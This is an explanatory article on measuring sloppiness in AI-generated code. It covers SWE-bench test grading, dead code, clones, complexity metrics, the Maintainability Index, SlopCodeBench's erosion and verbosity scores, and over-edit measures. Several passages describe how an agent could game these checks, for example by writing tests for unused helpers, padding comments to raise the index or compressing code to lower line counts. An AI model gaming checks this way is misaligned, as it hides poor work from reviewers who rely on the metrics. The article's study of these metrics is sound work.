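# Measuring sloppy code in AI-generated software: dead code, churn, unnecessary edits and maintainability

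## What is sloppy code, and why do passing tests miss it?

Sloppy code works as tested but makes avoidable work for whoever reads or changes it next. It may copy a function that exists elsewhere in the project, check for a situation that cannot arise, or rewrite lines that had nothing wrong with them. People wrote such code long before language models did, but it matters more now because models produce so much code and the usual way of grading their work gives sloppy and tidy solutions the same score. Programmers often call it "slop", a word that *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) applies to low-quality, high-volume code.

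### From request to merged change

Much of this code comes from coding agents such as Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI. A coding agent is a language model that works on programming tasks by reading files, editing code and running commands in a loop. Given a developer's request, such as a bug report, it searches the project for the relevant files, edits them, runs the program, reads any error messages and edits again.

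The outcome is a patch, or diff, which is the set of lines a change adds and removes. In a shared project, contributors usually submit the patch as a pull request so that it can be reviewed before it becomes part of the project. A maintainer, who decides which changes the project accepts, then reads it and merges it, asks for revisions or rejects it.

Sloppy code first causes trouble for the people who have to read it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed developers who work with coding agents, and 59% rated understanding and reviewing code they had not written as very or extremely demanding. About 41% often encountered over-engineered solutions, and 65% had noticed code becoming more complex, bloated or hard to maintain over time. These are developers' impressions, not measurements of the code, so we can't tell from them how much worse the code became or whether the agents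 were the cause.

### How test-based grading works

A test is a short program that runs part of a larger one on a known input and checks the result. SWE-bench is the best-known benchmark that grades agents with tests, and most later work on sloppy code either builds on it or reacts against it.

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* from about 90,000 pull requests to 12 popular Python projects. They kept the merged ones that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests. Then they ran those tests before and after applying the human fix and discarded any task in which no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks. In each task, a model receives the issue text and the whole codebase, which averages 438,000 lines, and has to produce a patch.

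Two sets of tests decide the grade. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and must pass after the patch is applied, to check that it fixes the reported problem. The pass-to-pass tests already pass on the original code and must still pass afterward, to guard against breaking something else. The median number of pass-to-pass tests per task is 51. A task counts as resolved if the patch applies and every test passes, and a model's score is the percentage of tasks it resolves. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the model has no access to the tests.

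This arrangement needs no human judge, gives the same answer every time, and leaves a model free to solve the problem in its own way. It also suits training because, as Sebastian (2026) points out in *If coding is solved, what now?*, an essay from the company Earendil, hidden tests yield a clear reward signal, whereas judging sloppiness often takes human intuition and taste. Scores have risen accordingly. In 2023, the best model in the SWE-bench paper, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) ran 18 recent models on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that engineers had screened for fairness, and the models resolved between 64.0% and 89.4%. The tasks and tooling differ, but those differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

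The grade measures how the code behaves on the inputs the tests use, and no step examines the patch itself. Two patches that return the same values on those inputs get the same grade, even if one is ten times as long or duplicates half a file. Jimenez and colleagues warned at the outset that generated code was often less comprehensive, efficient or readable than human solutions, and that the models tended to solve the exact problem with little regard for the style of the surrounding project.

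Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and found serious flaws in the tests or the task description in 59.4% of them. The rate for the whole benchmark is presumably lower, because the audit covered tasks the model struggled with. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution did not need. For example, one set of tests imported a function named `get_annotation`, a name that did not appear in the task description, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. Such tests restrict how a patch is written, but the restrictions are unrelated to its quality. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026, citing these flaws and evidence that some of the solutions were in models' training data.

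### One bug, two patches

A small example makes the blind spot concrete. Here is a Python function that computes an average:

```python
def mean(xs):
    return sum(xs) / len(xs)
```

Given an empty list, it divides by zero and crashes. Suppose an issue asks for it to return 0.0 in that case. Two tests will do for grading:

```python
def test_empty():       # fails before the patch, must pass after it
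    assert mean([]) == 0.0

def test_ordinary():    # passes before the patch, must still pass
    assert mean([1, 2, 3]) == 2.0
```

The clean patch adds two lines and touches nothing else:

```diff
 def mean(xs):
+    if not xs:
+        return 0.0
     return sum(xs) / len(xs)
```

The sloppy patch adds thirteen lines of code and removes the one that did the work:

```diff
+def _is_number(x):
+    return isinstance(x, (int, float))
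+
+
 def mean(xs):
-    return sum(xs) / len(xs)
+    try:
+        if not isinstance(xs, list):
+            return 0.0
+        total = 0.0
+        for x in xs:
+            total += x
+        if len(xs) == 0:
+            return 0.0
+        return total / len(xs)
+    except Exception:
+        return 0.0
```

Both patches pass both tests. A reviewer of the clean patch only has to decide whether 0.0 is the right answer for an empty list.

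The sloppy one takes longer to review because the reviewer has to check things the issue never raised. One is whether the new loop gives the same results as the old call to `sum`. Since version 3.12, Python's built-in `sum` has added floating-point numbers more accurately than a plain loop, so some averages will now differ in the last digit. The type check causes a worse problem with tuples, which behave much like lists and which Python programmers often use to store numbers. The old function returned 2.0 for the tuple `(1, 2, 3)`, but the new one returns 0.0 without any warning. The `try`/`except` block also hides problems, because it catches every error raised inside it. A missing value in a list used to stop the program with an error message that pointed to the bad data. Now the caller receives 0.0, a believable number that may end up in a chart or an invoice. Nothing calls `_is_number`,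 but the reviewer has to search the project to be sure of that, and so will the next person who comes across it.

Better tests would catch some of these problems. The sloppy patch would fail a test that uses a tuple as input, and it would also fail one that checks for an error when a value is missing. But no check on return values can detect the unused helper, because the helper doesn't affect any return value. Test-based grading therefore has two separate gaps. The first is that the tests cover too few inputs, which adding more tests can partly fix. The second is that tests can't detect properties of the code that don't change its behaviour, so somebody has to read the code to find them.

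In real patches, tests seem to miss differences in behavior more often than one might expect because they try too few inputs. Goel and colleagues undid the separate blocks of agents' patches one at a time and reran the tests. On SWE-bench Verified, an average of 11% of a patch's code blocks were unneeded, meaning that every test still passed without them. The researchers then tried extra inputs on most of these blocks and found that 89% of those they tried changed what the program did, for instance by raising or swallowing an exception. The rest were inert guards and duplicate checks. Human developers' patches, graded by the same tests, contained slightly more unneeded code on average than the agents' did, so sloppiness should not be treated as peculiar to machines.

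### The working vocabulary

*Dead code* is code that can never run or whose result is never used, such as `_is_number`. A *clone* is a stretch of code that duplicates another, exactly or with small changes. If the project already had an `average` function with the same loop in another file, the new loop would be a clone of it, and anyone who fixed a bug in one copy would have to remember to fix the other.

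*Over-editing* means changing more code than the task requires, as the sloppy patch does when it replaces a working call to `sum`. Patch length alone is a poor measure of over-editing. In 2023 Jimenez and colleagues found that models' patches were less than half as long as human ones. In 2026 Goel and colleagues found that the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer had, but 61% of the edits not strictly needed for the task were additions or changes to tests, which a reviewer may well welcome.

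*Churn* is the share of newly written lines that developers change or delete soon afterwards, often within two weeks. If a colleague soon removes the unused helper, its lines count towards churn. So do lines that developers rewrite because the requirements changed, which is one reason to treat the figure with care.

*Maintainability* is how easily people can understand, correct and extend a piece of code. *Technical debt* is the future work that a shortcut creates. The team saves time today but spends more time later working around the shortcut or undoing it. For the sloppy `mean`, that work would start when a customer asks why a report shows an average of zero.

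### How wide the range of faults is

Generated code has other faults besides unneeded lines. The online *Taxonomy of Quality Issues* sorts the faults into nine dimensions, including correctness, security, compliance with law and licences, robustness to abnormal inputs, and maintainability. Tests mainly check correctness. They can also catch robustness and security faults if someone thinks to write a test with the awkward or hostile input. They can't detect copyright infringement, which the taxonomy lists under compliance, or most of what makes code hard to modify.

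Practitioners' complaints are similarly varied. *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) groups the risks practitioners described into themes. The table lists five of these themes with the study's counts. The last column is inferred from how tests work and is not from the study.

| Theme | Count | Could a test catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rework: effort to rewrite, correct or revert generated code | 33 | No; the effort comes after the code is in use |
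| Context misalignment: code that overlooks the project's requirements | 23 | Only where someone has turned the requirement into a test |
| Incorrect, fabricated or irrelevant code | 20 | Often, if a test runs the faulty part |
| Overreliance on AI, with loss of developers' own knowledge | 16 | No |
| Testing problems, such as missing or unreliable tests | 8 | No; an absent test cannot fail |

Incorrect code, the problem that tests catch best, is the third most common theme, after rework and context misalignment. But the counts reflect what practitioners chose to mention, and those who already run tests will have less incorrect code to complain about.

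In cases of context misalignment, the information an agent needs may be nowhere in the code. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) tested this by having three models try to repair 25 defective pull requests that broke their projects' rules. Where the defect was visible in the code, the models working alone succeeded in 14 or 15 of 15 runs. Across all the defects, their success rates were between 26% and 46%, and the shortfall was in conventions and architectural rules that weren't visible in the code. With outside feedback on the violations, the rates rose to between 69% and 93%. The models could therefore make most of these repairs once they knew that a rule existed, but an ordinary test suite seldom provides that information.

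Large surveys of code confirm that most detectable faults are not correctness errors. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) ran analysis tools over AI-written changes in public projects and found 432,748 code smells, which made up 89.3% of the issues. Code smells are patterns that suggest poor design, though the program may run well. One, from ArchiveBox, was a catch-all exception handler that silently hid failures to load a data file, the same problem as in the sloppy `mean`. These tools apply fixed rules, and many of their warnings are about harmless details, so the total is better evidence of the kind of fault than of the damage it does.

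Evidence suggests that a model's test pass rate is not a reliable guide to how tidy its code is. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (2026) profiled 65,663 Python programs by 73 models and found that models with similar functional performance could differ clearly in maintainability and structure. A review of the field, *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), cites a preprint from the code-analysis vendor Sonar that found no direct correlation between a model's pass rate and the number of issues in its passing solutions. Sonar sells a tool that finds such issues and has an interest in the conclusion, but the larger study's findings are consistent with it.

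### Three questions that are easy to confuse

People who call a patch sloppy may mean that it looks bad, that it will slow down later work, or that a maintainer would reject it. Each of these claims needs its own kind of evidence.

A reader, or a program with a list of rules, can tell from the text alone whether code looks bad. This is the easiest of the three to measure. An analysis tool would flag the unused helper and the catch-all `except` in the sloppy `mean` within a second.

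Whether code slows later work depends on what that work is. Orlanski and colleagues give the example of a code search program built around regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text. The program may be neat and pass every test, but if it later needs to match code by its grammatical structure, the whole design would have to be replaced. Conversely, code that looks sloppy may do little harm. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), a study of agents working through chains of twenty requests, found that verified agent code was nearly as good a base for further work as human code. The problems came from mistakes that the agents had failed to notice and then built upon. If this finding holds up, some of what analysis tools flag slows the next developer very little.

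Whether a patch is accepted depends on the project and its maintainers. Goel and colleagues cite a study in which maintainers would have declined to merge roughly half of the patches that passed SWE-bench's tests, so passing tests is not enough for acceptance. But a refusal does not prove that the code was poor. A maintainer may lack the time to review it, and generative AI has made that shortage more pressing, according to *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026). Maintainers might also refuse even the clean version of `mean` because they disagree with its behavior. Python's own `statistics.mean` raises an error on an empty list, and a maintainer who thinks that is correct would reject both patches for the same reason, regardless of which is tidier.

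## What can be measured from the code itself?

Static analysis can measure a good deal about code without running it. A tool reads the source text, works out its grammatical structure and counts what is there. This needs no tests, takes seconds and gives the same result every time. That consistency is useful because asking a language model to judge the code, the obvious alternative, can give erratic results. Sebastian compares a model's rating of code from 1 to 10 to a random number generator. He adds that a model choosing between two solutions may change its preference when they are renamed, though larger models do this less.

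### Dead code

The easiest dead code to find sits inside a single function:

```python
def load(path):
    size = os.path.getsize(path)   # nothing reads size
    return Path(path).read_text()
    print("finished")              # the function has already returned
```

A tool finds the unreachable `print` by building a graph of the function, with an arrow from each statement to whatever can run next, and following the arrows from the first line. No arrow leads past `return`, so the `print` can never run. The tool finds the unused `size` by checking whether any later statement reads the value before the function ends or another assignment replaces it. The call to `getsize` still runs, and it stops the program if the file is missing, so a developer can safely delete the name but should think before deleting the call.

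To find unused functions, a tool has to examine the whole project. It starts from the entry points, which are the places where execution can begin, such as the main script or a command that users type. It marks every function that the entry points call, then every function that those functions call, and continues until it finds nothing new. Any function still unmarked is dead code. In the sloppy patch from the previous section, the entry point `mean` calls `isinstance` and `len` but not `_is_number`, so `_is_number` stays unmarked.

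Most false alarms about dead code come from an incomplete list of entry points. A Python program can build a function's name from text while it runs, as in `getattr(handlers, "on_" + event)`, so a search for `on_click` finds the definition but no callers. The only mention of a plugin's function may be in a configuration file. Web frameworks call functions that a developer has labelled with a decorator, and Python itself calls methods with double-underscore names, such as `__len__`. The callers of a library's public functions are in other people's projects, which the tool can't search.

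*scb-check*, the measuring tool that accompanies SlopCodeBench, flags functions that only pass their arguments to another function. It skips functions that have decorators, have double-underscore names or implement an inherited interface, because other code may depend on them.

A tool can also miss dead code. If a test calls a helper, the tool counts the helper as used even when the product never calls it, so an agent that writes a test for every helper it adds can hide dead code.

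Human programmers leave plenty of dead code too. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared 19,816 AI-generated files from public projects with 36,467 human-written files from the same projects. The researchers ran CodeQL, a tool that searches code for known kinds of fault, and the same three alerts were the most common in both groups: an assigned value that nothing reads, dead code, and an exception handler that catches everything. In total, AI code had 12.8 alerts per thousand lines and human code had 11.6. The true difference may be larger, because the researchers identified AI files by comments that mention an AI tool, so the human group may include AI-generated files that had no such comment.

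### Clones

Researchers sort clones into four types by how much the copy differs from the original. Suppose the original sums a list with `total = 0.0` followed by `for x in xs: total += x`.

| Type | What may differ | A clone of the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Spacing, layout and comments | The same code with a comment above it |
| 2 | Names and literal values as well | `s = 0.0`, then `for p in prices: s += p` |
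| 3 | A few added, removed or altered statements as well | The type 2 copy with a line that skips missing prices |
| 4 | The whole text, as long as the code does the same job | `total = sum(xs)` |

Token-based detectors compare code as sequences of tokens, such as `if`, `(`, `count` and `=`. *Sloppy*, a scanner for repetitive code, removes whitespace and comments, then looks for token sequences that occur more than once. That is enough to find type 1 clones. It also matches sequences in which up to two tokens at a time differ, which catches some type 2 and type 3 clones. Other detectors replace every name with the same placeholder before comparing, so a copy with consistently renamed variables matches exactly.

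Tree-based detectors first parse the code into a syntax tree, in which a loop is one branch and the statements inside it are smaller branches. *scb-check* computes a short fingerprint, or hash, for each block of the tree and reports a clone when two or more blocks have the same hash. This is fast, and it never matches a stretch of code that starts or ends partway through a statement. But inserting one line changes the hash of the whole block around it, so an exact comparison of hashes misses a type 3 clone unless a smaller block inside it still matches.

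Neither method reliably finds type 4. The loop in the sloppy `mean` duplicates the built-in `sum`, apart from rounding in the last digit, but the two have almost no text in common. This matters for AI-written code because an agent that hasn't found a project's existing helper will usually write its own version, which may look nothing like the old one.

The result also depends on whether the detector compares code across files. Mao and colleagues found that duplicates made up 18.7% of lines in the AI files and 25.9% in the human ones, contrary to what complaints about AI code would suggest. Nearly all of the gap came from copies in different files. Within single files, the shares were 1.9% for AI code and 1.7% for human code, so a detector that checked one file at a time would have found little difference. The researchers interpret the human copying across files as systematic reuse, for example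 of shared templates. That is plausible, but a clone count can't confirm it because it includes both deliberate reuse and careless copying.

### Branches and nesting

Thomas McCabe proposed cyclomatic complexity in 1976 as a count of the independent paths through a piece of code. A tool computes it by starting at 1 and adding one for each decision. Radon, a common Python tool, adds one for each `if`, `elif`, `for`, `while`, `except`, `and` or `or`, according to its manual, *Introduction to Code Metrics*. An `else` adds nothing, because the decision was made at the `if`. The original `mean` scores 1 and the clean patch scores 2. The sloppy patch scores 5 because it has two `if` statements, a `for` and an `except`.

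This method gives every decision the same weight, however hard it is to follow. In their first write-up of the benchmark, Orlanski and colleagues show a statement by GPT-5.2 that consists of one `if` and six near-identical function calls joined by `or`. The statement is clumsy, and a dictionary lookup would have worked, but a reader can understand it quickly. It adds 6 to the complexity of its function, the same amount that six nested loops would add.

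Cognitive complexity, which G. Ann Campbell described in 2018, is meant to correct for this. It adds one point for each break in the straight-line flow, plus one more for every level of nesting around it, and counts an unbroken run of the same logical operator only once. GPT-5.2's statement scores 2, while the six nested loops score 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 = 21. The sloppy `mean` scores 4 and the clean one 1. Nothing in the sloppy version is nested deeply enough to add extra points, and its faults have little to do with nesting.

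Averages of these scores hardly separate human code from AI code. Mao and colleagues found a mean cyclomatic complexity of 2.62 per function in AI files and 2.47 in human ones, a difference of 0.03 standard deviations. Maximum nesting depth differed somewhat more, with AI code deeper by 0.17 standard deviations. An average can also hide a very complex function. A program with twenty functions of complexity 1 and one of complexity 40 has an unremarkable mean of 2.9.

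### Halstead volume and the Maintainability Index

Halstead volume measures size in symbols instead of lines. The tool divides the code into operators, such as `+`, and operands, such as variable names and numbers. If N is the total number of symbols and η is the number of different ones, the volume is

```text
V = N × log₂ η
```

The expression `a*b + a*c` has three operators and four operands, so N is 7. The different symbols are `*`, `+`, `a`, `b` and `c`, so η is 5 and the volume V is 16.3. If the tool ignores brackets, rewriting the expression as `a*(b + c)` reduces N to 5 and V to 11.6. Volume is therefore higher when the same calculation is written at greater length, which makes it useful for measuring bloat.

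Paul Oman and Jack Hagemeister proposed the Maintainability Index in 1992. As *Ghost Echoes Revealed* (2024) explains, it combines lines of code, cyclomatic complexity, Halstead volume and the density of comments into a single number. The common form leaves out the comments:

```text
MI = 171 − 5.2 ln V − 0.23 CC − 16.2 ln LOC
```

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and a higher score is supposed to mean code that is easier to maintain. The constants come from fitting regression models to data. According to an account quoted in yegor256's *Maintainability Index*, the index's developers built about 50 models and kept the one that seemed most widely applicable. The weights therefore reflect the software they had available more than thirty years ago.

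The maintainability index mostly measures length. A module with a volume of 1,000, a complexity of 10 and 100 lines scores 171 − 35.9 − 2.3 − 74.6 = 58.2. Adding thirty decisions would lower the score by only 6.9, even though that would make almost any function very hard to work on. Doubling both the lines and the volume, with no change in complexity, would lower it by 14.8.

Comments can badly distort the maintainability index. Radon uses a version with an extra term, 50 sin(√(2.4C)), where C is the percentage of comment lines converted to radians. The sloppy `mean` file has 14 source lines to the clean file's 4, which lowers its score by 20.3 points. Its extra branches lower it by another 0.9, and its larger volume by a few more. If an agent then added comments until they made up a fifth of the lines, the extra term would add 39.6 points, and the sloppy file would score higher than the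 clean one. The first version of SlopCodeBench counted such "narration comments" as a form of verbosity, so adding them would improve the file's maintainability index but worsen its verbosity score.

Another problem is that the index usually starts from averages, which a few huge functions can dominate. In Mao and colleagues' data, AI functions contained more symbols on average than human ones (115 against 89), but the human functions had a higher mean volume (1,096 against 766) because a few of them were enormous. Comparing mean volumes would therefore make typical AI functions look leaner than they are.

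Specialists already know about these weaknesses. Heitlager, Kuipers and Visser (2007) discussed several problems with the index and sketched a different maintainability model. Radon's manual calls the index "very experimental" and advises users to take it less seriously than the other metrics. Teamscale, a company that sells a code analysis tool, doesn't compute the index and relies on manual reviews and separate figures for method length, nesting depth and duplication, among others. The company has a product to promote, but separate figures are easier to act on. If duplication rises from 5% to 12%, developers know what to look for, whereas a fall in the index from 58 to 51 could come from any of its parts.

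### Structural erosion

Orlanski and colleagues designed two measures for code that an agent extends again and again. Structural erosion is meant to detect a particular bad habit, which is adding each new feature to a function that is already complicated. It starts by giving every function f a mass, where SLOC is the number of source lines, leaving out blank lines and comments:

```text
mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f)

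erosion = (mass of functions with CC above 10) / (mass of all functions)
```

Length affects a function's mass less than complexity does, because the formula uses the square root of the line count. Doubling the complexity doubles the mass, but doubling the mass through length alone takes four times as many lines.

Consider a program with three functions:

| Function | CC | SLOC | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
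| A | 12 | 49 | 12 × 7 = 84 |
| B | 3 | 16 | 3 × 4 = 12 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 2 × 2 = 4 |

The total mass is 100. Only A is above the threshold, so erosion is 0.84.

Now a developer splits A into three functions with complexities of 5, 5 and 4 and lengths of 25, 16 and 16 lines. The complexities add up to 14, but each includes a starting 1, so all eleven of A's decisions are still there. The code is eight lines longer because of the new function headers and calls. No function exceeds 10 any more, so erosion falls from 0.84 to 0, whether or not the split makes the code easier to follow. If A did three separate jobs, each part is now easier to read and test. If the developer cut one continuous calculation at arbitrary points, the reader now has to jump between three functions to follow it.

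The threshold of 10 follows the bands that Radon uses, and a small change near it can have a large effect. With a complexity of 11, A would have a mass of 77 and the program's erosion would be 0.83. Removing one more `if` would reduce the erosion to 0. Orlanski and colleagues tried cutoffs of 8, 10 and 12 and different ways of weighting length, and reported that these choices did not change their conclusions. This is reassuring for averages over thousands of program versions, but less helpful to a team tracking one small program.

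Erosion can also rise when a program improves. If B is dead code, deleting it reduces the total mass to 88 and raises erosion from 0.84 to 0.95. Adding simple but pointless functions lowers erosion, because they increase only the total mass.

### Verbosity

Verbosity is the share of lines that are either wasteful in a recognisable way or copies:

```text
verbosity = |flagged lines ∪ clone lines| / all lines of code
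```

The ∪ sign means a line that is both flagged and cloned counts once. A line is flagged if it matches any of 137 rules for AST-grep, a tool that searches the syntax tree for patterns. Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, the benchmark's public results page, gives examples of the rules. One flags `a < b and b < c`, which Python programmers can shorten to `a < b < c`. Others flag hand-written code for finding a minimum, or a loop over `range(len(items))` where `enumerate` would be clearer.

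Suppose the rules flag 30 lines of a 200-line program and the clone detector flags 40, with 10 lines flagged by both. That is 30 + 40 − 10 = 60 distinct lines, so verbosity is 60/200 = 0.30. If an agent then adds 100 lines of unneeded code that matches no rule and copies nothing, verbosity drops to 60/300 = 0.20. Waste that neither the rules nor the clone detector catches improves the score because it increases the total number of lines but not the number flagged.

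Most of a typical verbosity score comes from the rules, so the choice of rules matters a lot. On Snorkel AI's page, the rules flag 24.9% of GPT 5.5's lines and clones account for 4.7%, for a combined verbosity score of 0.269. Orlanski and colleagues wrote the rules to catch wasteful patterns that agents produce. This is a sensible way to detect agents' bad habits, but it biases any comparison with people, whose own bad habits may not be on the list.

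Comparing flagged lines with cloned lines helps gauge the tilt, because clone detection doesn't depend on a list of known habits. Across the 19 agent runs on Snorkel AI's page, the rules flag about 31% of lines on average, and clones make up about 10%. In the 48 human projects listed in an earlier version of Orlanski and colleagues' paper, the averages were about 11% and 6%. The agents' average is almost three times the human one for flagged lines and about one and a half times for clones. The difference between these ratios may be partly real, since agents could well be wordier without copying much more. The rules may also have changed between the two sets of measurements, so the comparison is rough.

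### Versions, size and local custom

SlopCodeBench has changed how it defines its measures. The first version calculated verbosity partly by having a language model apply 45 criteria, and added the share of functions that were trivial wrappers or had only one caller. Its erosion score included warnings from a style checker. Orlanski and colleagues wrote then that they used "slop" for surface patterns without implying a judgement of overall quality, and that caution still applies to the current formulas. These no longer use the language model, so anyone with the same code and the same version of the tool can reproduce the result.

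Verbosity scores differ more between versions than erosion scores do. Snorkel AI's page lists 341 patterns, or 205 different rules after removing duplicates, while the paper has 137. For GPT 5.3 Codex, both give an erosion of 0.64, but verbosity is 0.46 in the paper and 0.336 on the page. The same is true of GPT 5.4 and GPT 5.5, with smaller gaps. Adding rules should raise verbosity, so the lower scores must come from some other change in the calculation or the runs. Until that change is identified, verbosity scores from different releases can't be reliably compared.

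Program size also affects the scores, especially erosion, because one function can make up most of the mass in a small program. Among the 48 human projects, aggregate-prefixes, with about 600 lines, had an erosion of 0, while scdlbot, with 1,600, had 0.93. Large projects can also have extreme scores, but they have many functions to balance one another. Agents' benchmark programs tend to be small compared with mature projects, so size may explain some of the difference between the two groups. A fair comparison would match programs by length and purpose.

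A project's own conventions are harder to correct for. Suppose the maintainers of a machine-learning library deliberately keep each model's code in one file, even where that means repeating it. This would raise the library's verbosity, but researchers could read all the code for a model without following references around the library. An agent that followed this convention when contributing a new model would add many clones, even though it did what the maintainers wanted. If it instead moved the repeated code into shared functions, the verbosity score would improve, but the maintainers would probably reject the pull request.

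*scb-check* can find clones and compute erosion in seven languages, but its pattern rules work only for Python. A TypeScript project can therefore get a low verbosity score simply because the tool doesn't check for most of what it counts in Python.

### Lines of code

The oldest measure is the number of lines, which can be counted in several ways. Radon counts total lines, source lines and logical lines, where each logical line contains exactly one statement. Two statements on one line count as one source line and two logical lines. A formatter that spreads a long function call over five lines raises the source line count without changing the program, so comparing source line counts is only fair if both programs have gone through the same formatter.

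Despite its crudeness, line count does surprisingly well. Sebastian reports that in Earendil's research and tests, the change in the number of lines was a "surprisingly effective metric for sloppiness". The essay doesn't give figures for this, so it is a practitioner's observation more than a result. The `mean` patches at least show why it might be true:

| Measure | Original | Clean patch | Sloppy patch |
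|---|---|---|---|
| Source lines | 2 | 4 | 14 |
| Functions with no caller | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cyclomatic complexity of `mean` | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Cognitive complexity of `mean` | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Total mass | 1.4 | 4.0 | 18.7 |
| Erosion | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The unused helper, the type check, the hand-written loop and the exception handler all add to the sloppy patch's line count. Erosion is 0 throughout, because no function comes near the threshold. Verbosity depends on the exact rules. *scb-check* has rules for defensive guards, and if they flagged the type check and the catch-all handler, each with its `return`, verbosity would be 4 lines out of 14, or 0.29. The tool's check for pass-through functions would skip `_is_number`, because `_is_number` calls a Python built-in and not another function in the project. The worst fault is that `mean` now returns 0.0 for a tuple, which can't be seen from any of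 the numbers in the table.

Orlanski and colleagues also found that line count tracked the cost of the agents' work more closely than their own measure, erosion. The strength of the relation was 0.50 for line count and 0.17 for erosion, where 0 means no relation. Part of this is nearly automatic, because every line of its own earlier code that an agent has to read adds to the cost, whether or not the line is sloppy. The result is therefore weak evidence of how hard each line was to understand.

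Line counts are most useful for comparing code written for the same task, such as two patches for the same issue. A patch that adds a feature will normally be longer than one that fixes a typo, even if neither is sloppy. Comparisons of whole files provide even weaker evidence. Mao and colleagues found an average of 171 source lines in AI files and 132 in human files, with comments making up 18% of the lines in both groups. But they had chosen human files of similar length wherever they could, so the remaining gap partly reflects how well the matching worked.

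Sebastian adds the warning that growth in lines would stop being a meaningful measure once people optimised for it. It is easy to see how. An agent that wants a low count can leave out error handling, skip the tests or squeeze several steps into one expression. The empty-list fix for `mean` doesn't need any extra lines at all:

```python
def mean(xs):
    return sum(xs) / (len(xs) or 1)
```

For an empty list, `len(xs)` is 0, which Python treats as false, so `or` substitutes 1 and the function divides 0 by 1 and returns 0.0. This version passes both tests and adds no net lines, so it is the best of the three patches by line count. The clean patch is two lines longer, but readers don't have to work out why the function divides by 1 when the list is empty.

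## How can an unnecessary edit be told from a necessary one?

You can't tell whether a patch changes too much unless you know how much it needed to change, and most tasks don't determine that. A developer could argue for any of three ways to fix the empty-list bug in `mean`: the two-line guard, the one-line `(len(xs) or 1)`, or a check in the code that calls `mean`, leaving the function itself unchanged.

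One option is to define the minimum as the shortest patch that passes the tests. Finding it requires searching through combinations of possible edits, which Goel and colleagues consider infeasible for a whole project. The shortest patch also depends on the tests. If the empty-list test were the only one, the shortest fix would be to make `mean` return 0.0 every time.

### Comparing with the developer's patch

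The simplest way to tell is to compare an AI system's patch with the one a developer wrote for the same issue. *Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung and colleagues, 2026) compared developers' patches with successful patches from 28 automated repair systems on SWE-bench Verified. The median system made 122% more changes than the developers, with 44% higher cyclomatic complexity. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also found that agents' patches were consistently longer, and argues that the extra length makes them hard for people to verify.

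Much of the extra length comes from tests. Goel and colleagues report that agents changed 2.33 lines for every line the developers changed, but this counts the agents' tests, and the developers' patches in the comparison contain no test files. Without test files the ratio falls to 1.09, and for code alone it is 0.86.

Even a fair comparison of size is a weak measure of quality. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) compares the number of files, lines and functions changed by the agent and the developer, but warns that equal counts don't make two patches equally maintainable. For example, an agent could match the developer on all three counts but edit the wrong function.

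The right size for a patch is certain in one special case, when the issue is already resolved and the correct patch changes no code. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) includes such tasks and measures the share of runs in which the agent leaves the code alone. Edits to comments, documentation and tests don't count as changes.

### Taking pieces out

Goel and colleagues' own method needs no reference patch. It undoes one block of a patch at a time and reruns the tests. If undoing any single block makes a test fail, the patch is *1-minimal*. This is much easier to check than whether a patch is the shortest possible, but it can misclassify both necessary and unnecessary edits.

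The sloppy `mean` handles an empty list twice, once with `if len(xs) == 0` and once with the catch-all `except`, which turns the division error into 0.0. If a tool removed each one separately, the tests would still pass and both would be marked unneeded, although removing both would break the fix. Large blocks can cause the opposite error, where unneeded code is counted as necessary. The researchers merge changes that have at most one unchanged line between them, and in the sloppy patch only the line `def mean(xs):` separates the unused helper from the rewritten body. The whole patch is therefore a single block, and it would get a perfect score because undoing it brings the bug back.

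Whether agents or developers have the smaller share of unneeded code depends on the check used. When the tests passed without a block, the researchers had a model write short scripts that called the changed code. They ran the scripts on the agent's patch, on the same patch without the block, and on the developer's patch. The table gives the average share of unneeded code blocks on SWE-bench Verified.

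| A block counts as needed if removing it | Agents: unneeded | Developers: unneeded |
|---|---|---|
| makes a test fail | 11.3% | 13.6% |
| makes a test fail, or loses behaviour that the developer's patch has | 7.5% | 3.0% |
| makes a test fail, or changes any behaviour the scripts detect | 2.2% | 3.0% |

The standard in the middle row puts agents at a disadvantage. Any block in a developer's patch that affects behaviour counts as needed, because the patch is compared with itself, while an agent's block counts only where the developer made the same choice. The standard in the last row counts too much code as needed, because it includes blocks that only hide an error. On patches with at least two code blocks, where the method can separate one block from another, the agents' deficit under the middle standard grows from 4.5 to 11.0 percentage points. The finding that agents leave less unneeded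 code than people is therefore fragile.

### Planting a bug with a known fix

To know in advance which edits were necessary, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, started from code that already worked. They took 400 tasks from BigCodeBench, a collection of Python problems with reference solutions and tests, and damaged each solution in one or two places, for example by changing `<` to `<=`, shifting a list index by one or inverting a condition. They kept a damaged program only if it failed the tests. The minimal repair is to undo the damage, which means changing just one token in half the tasks and never more than two lines.

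The main measure is how much further a model's repair is from the damaged program than the reference solution is:

```text
d(X, Y) = fewest token insertions, deletions and replacements
          that turn X into Y, divided by the token count of the longer one

excess edit distance = d(repair, damaged) − d(reference, damaged)

added complexity = cognitive complexity of repair
                   − cognitive complexity of reference
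```

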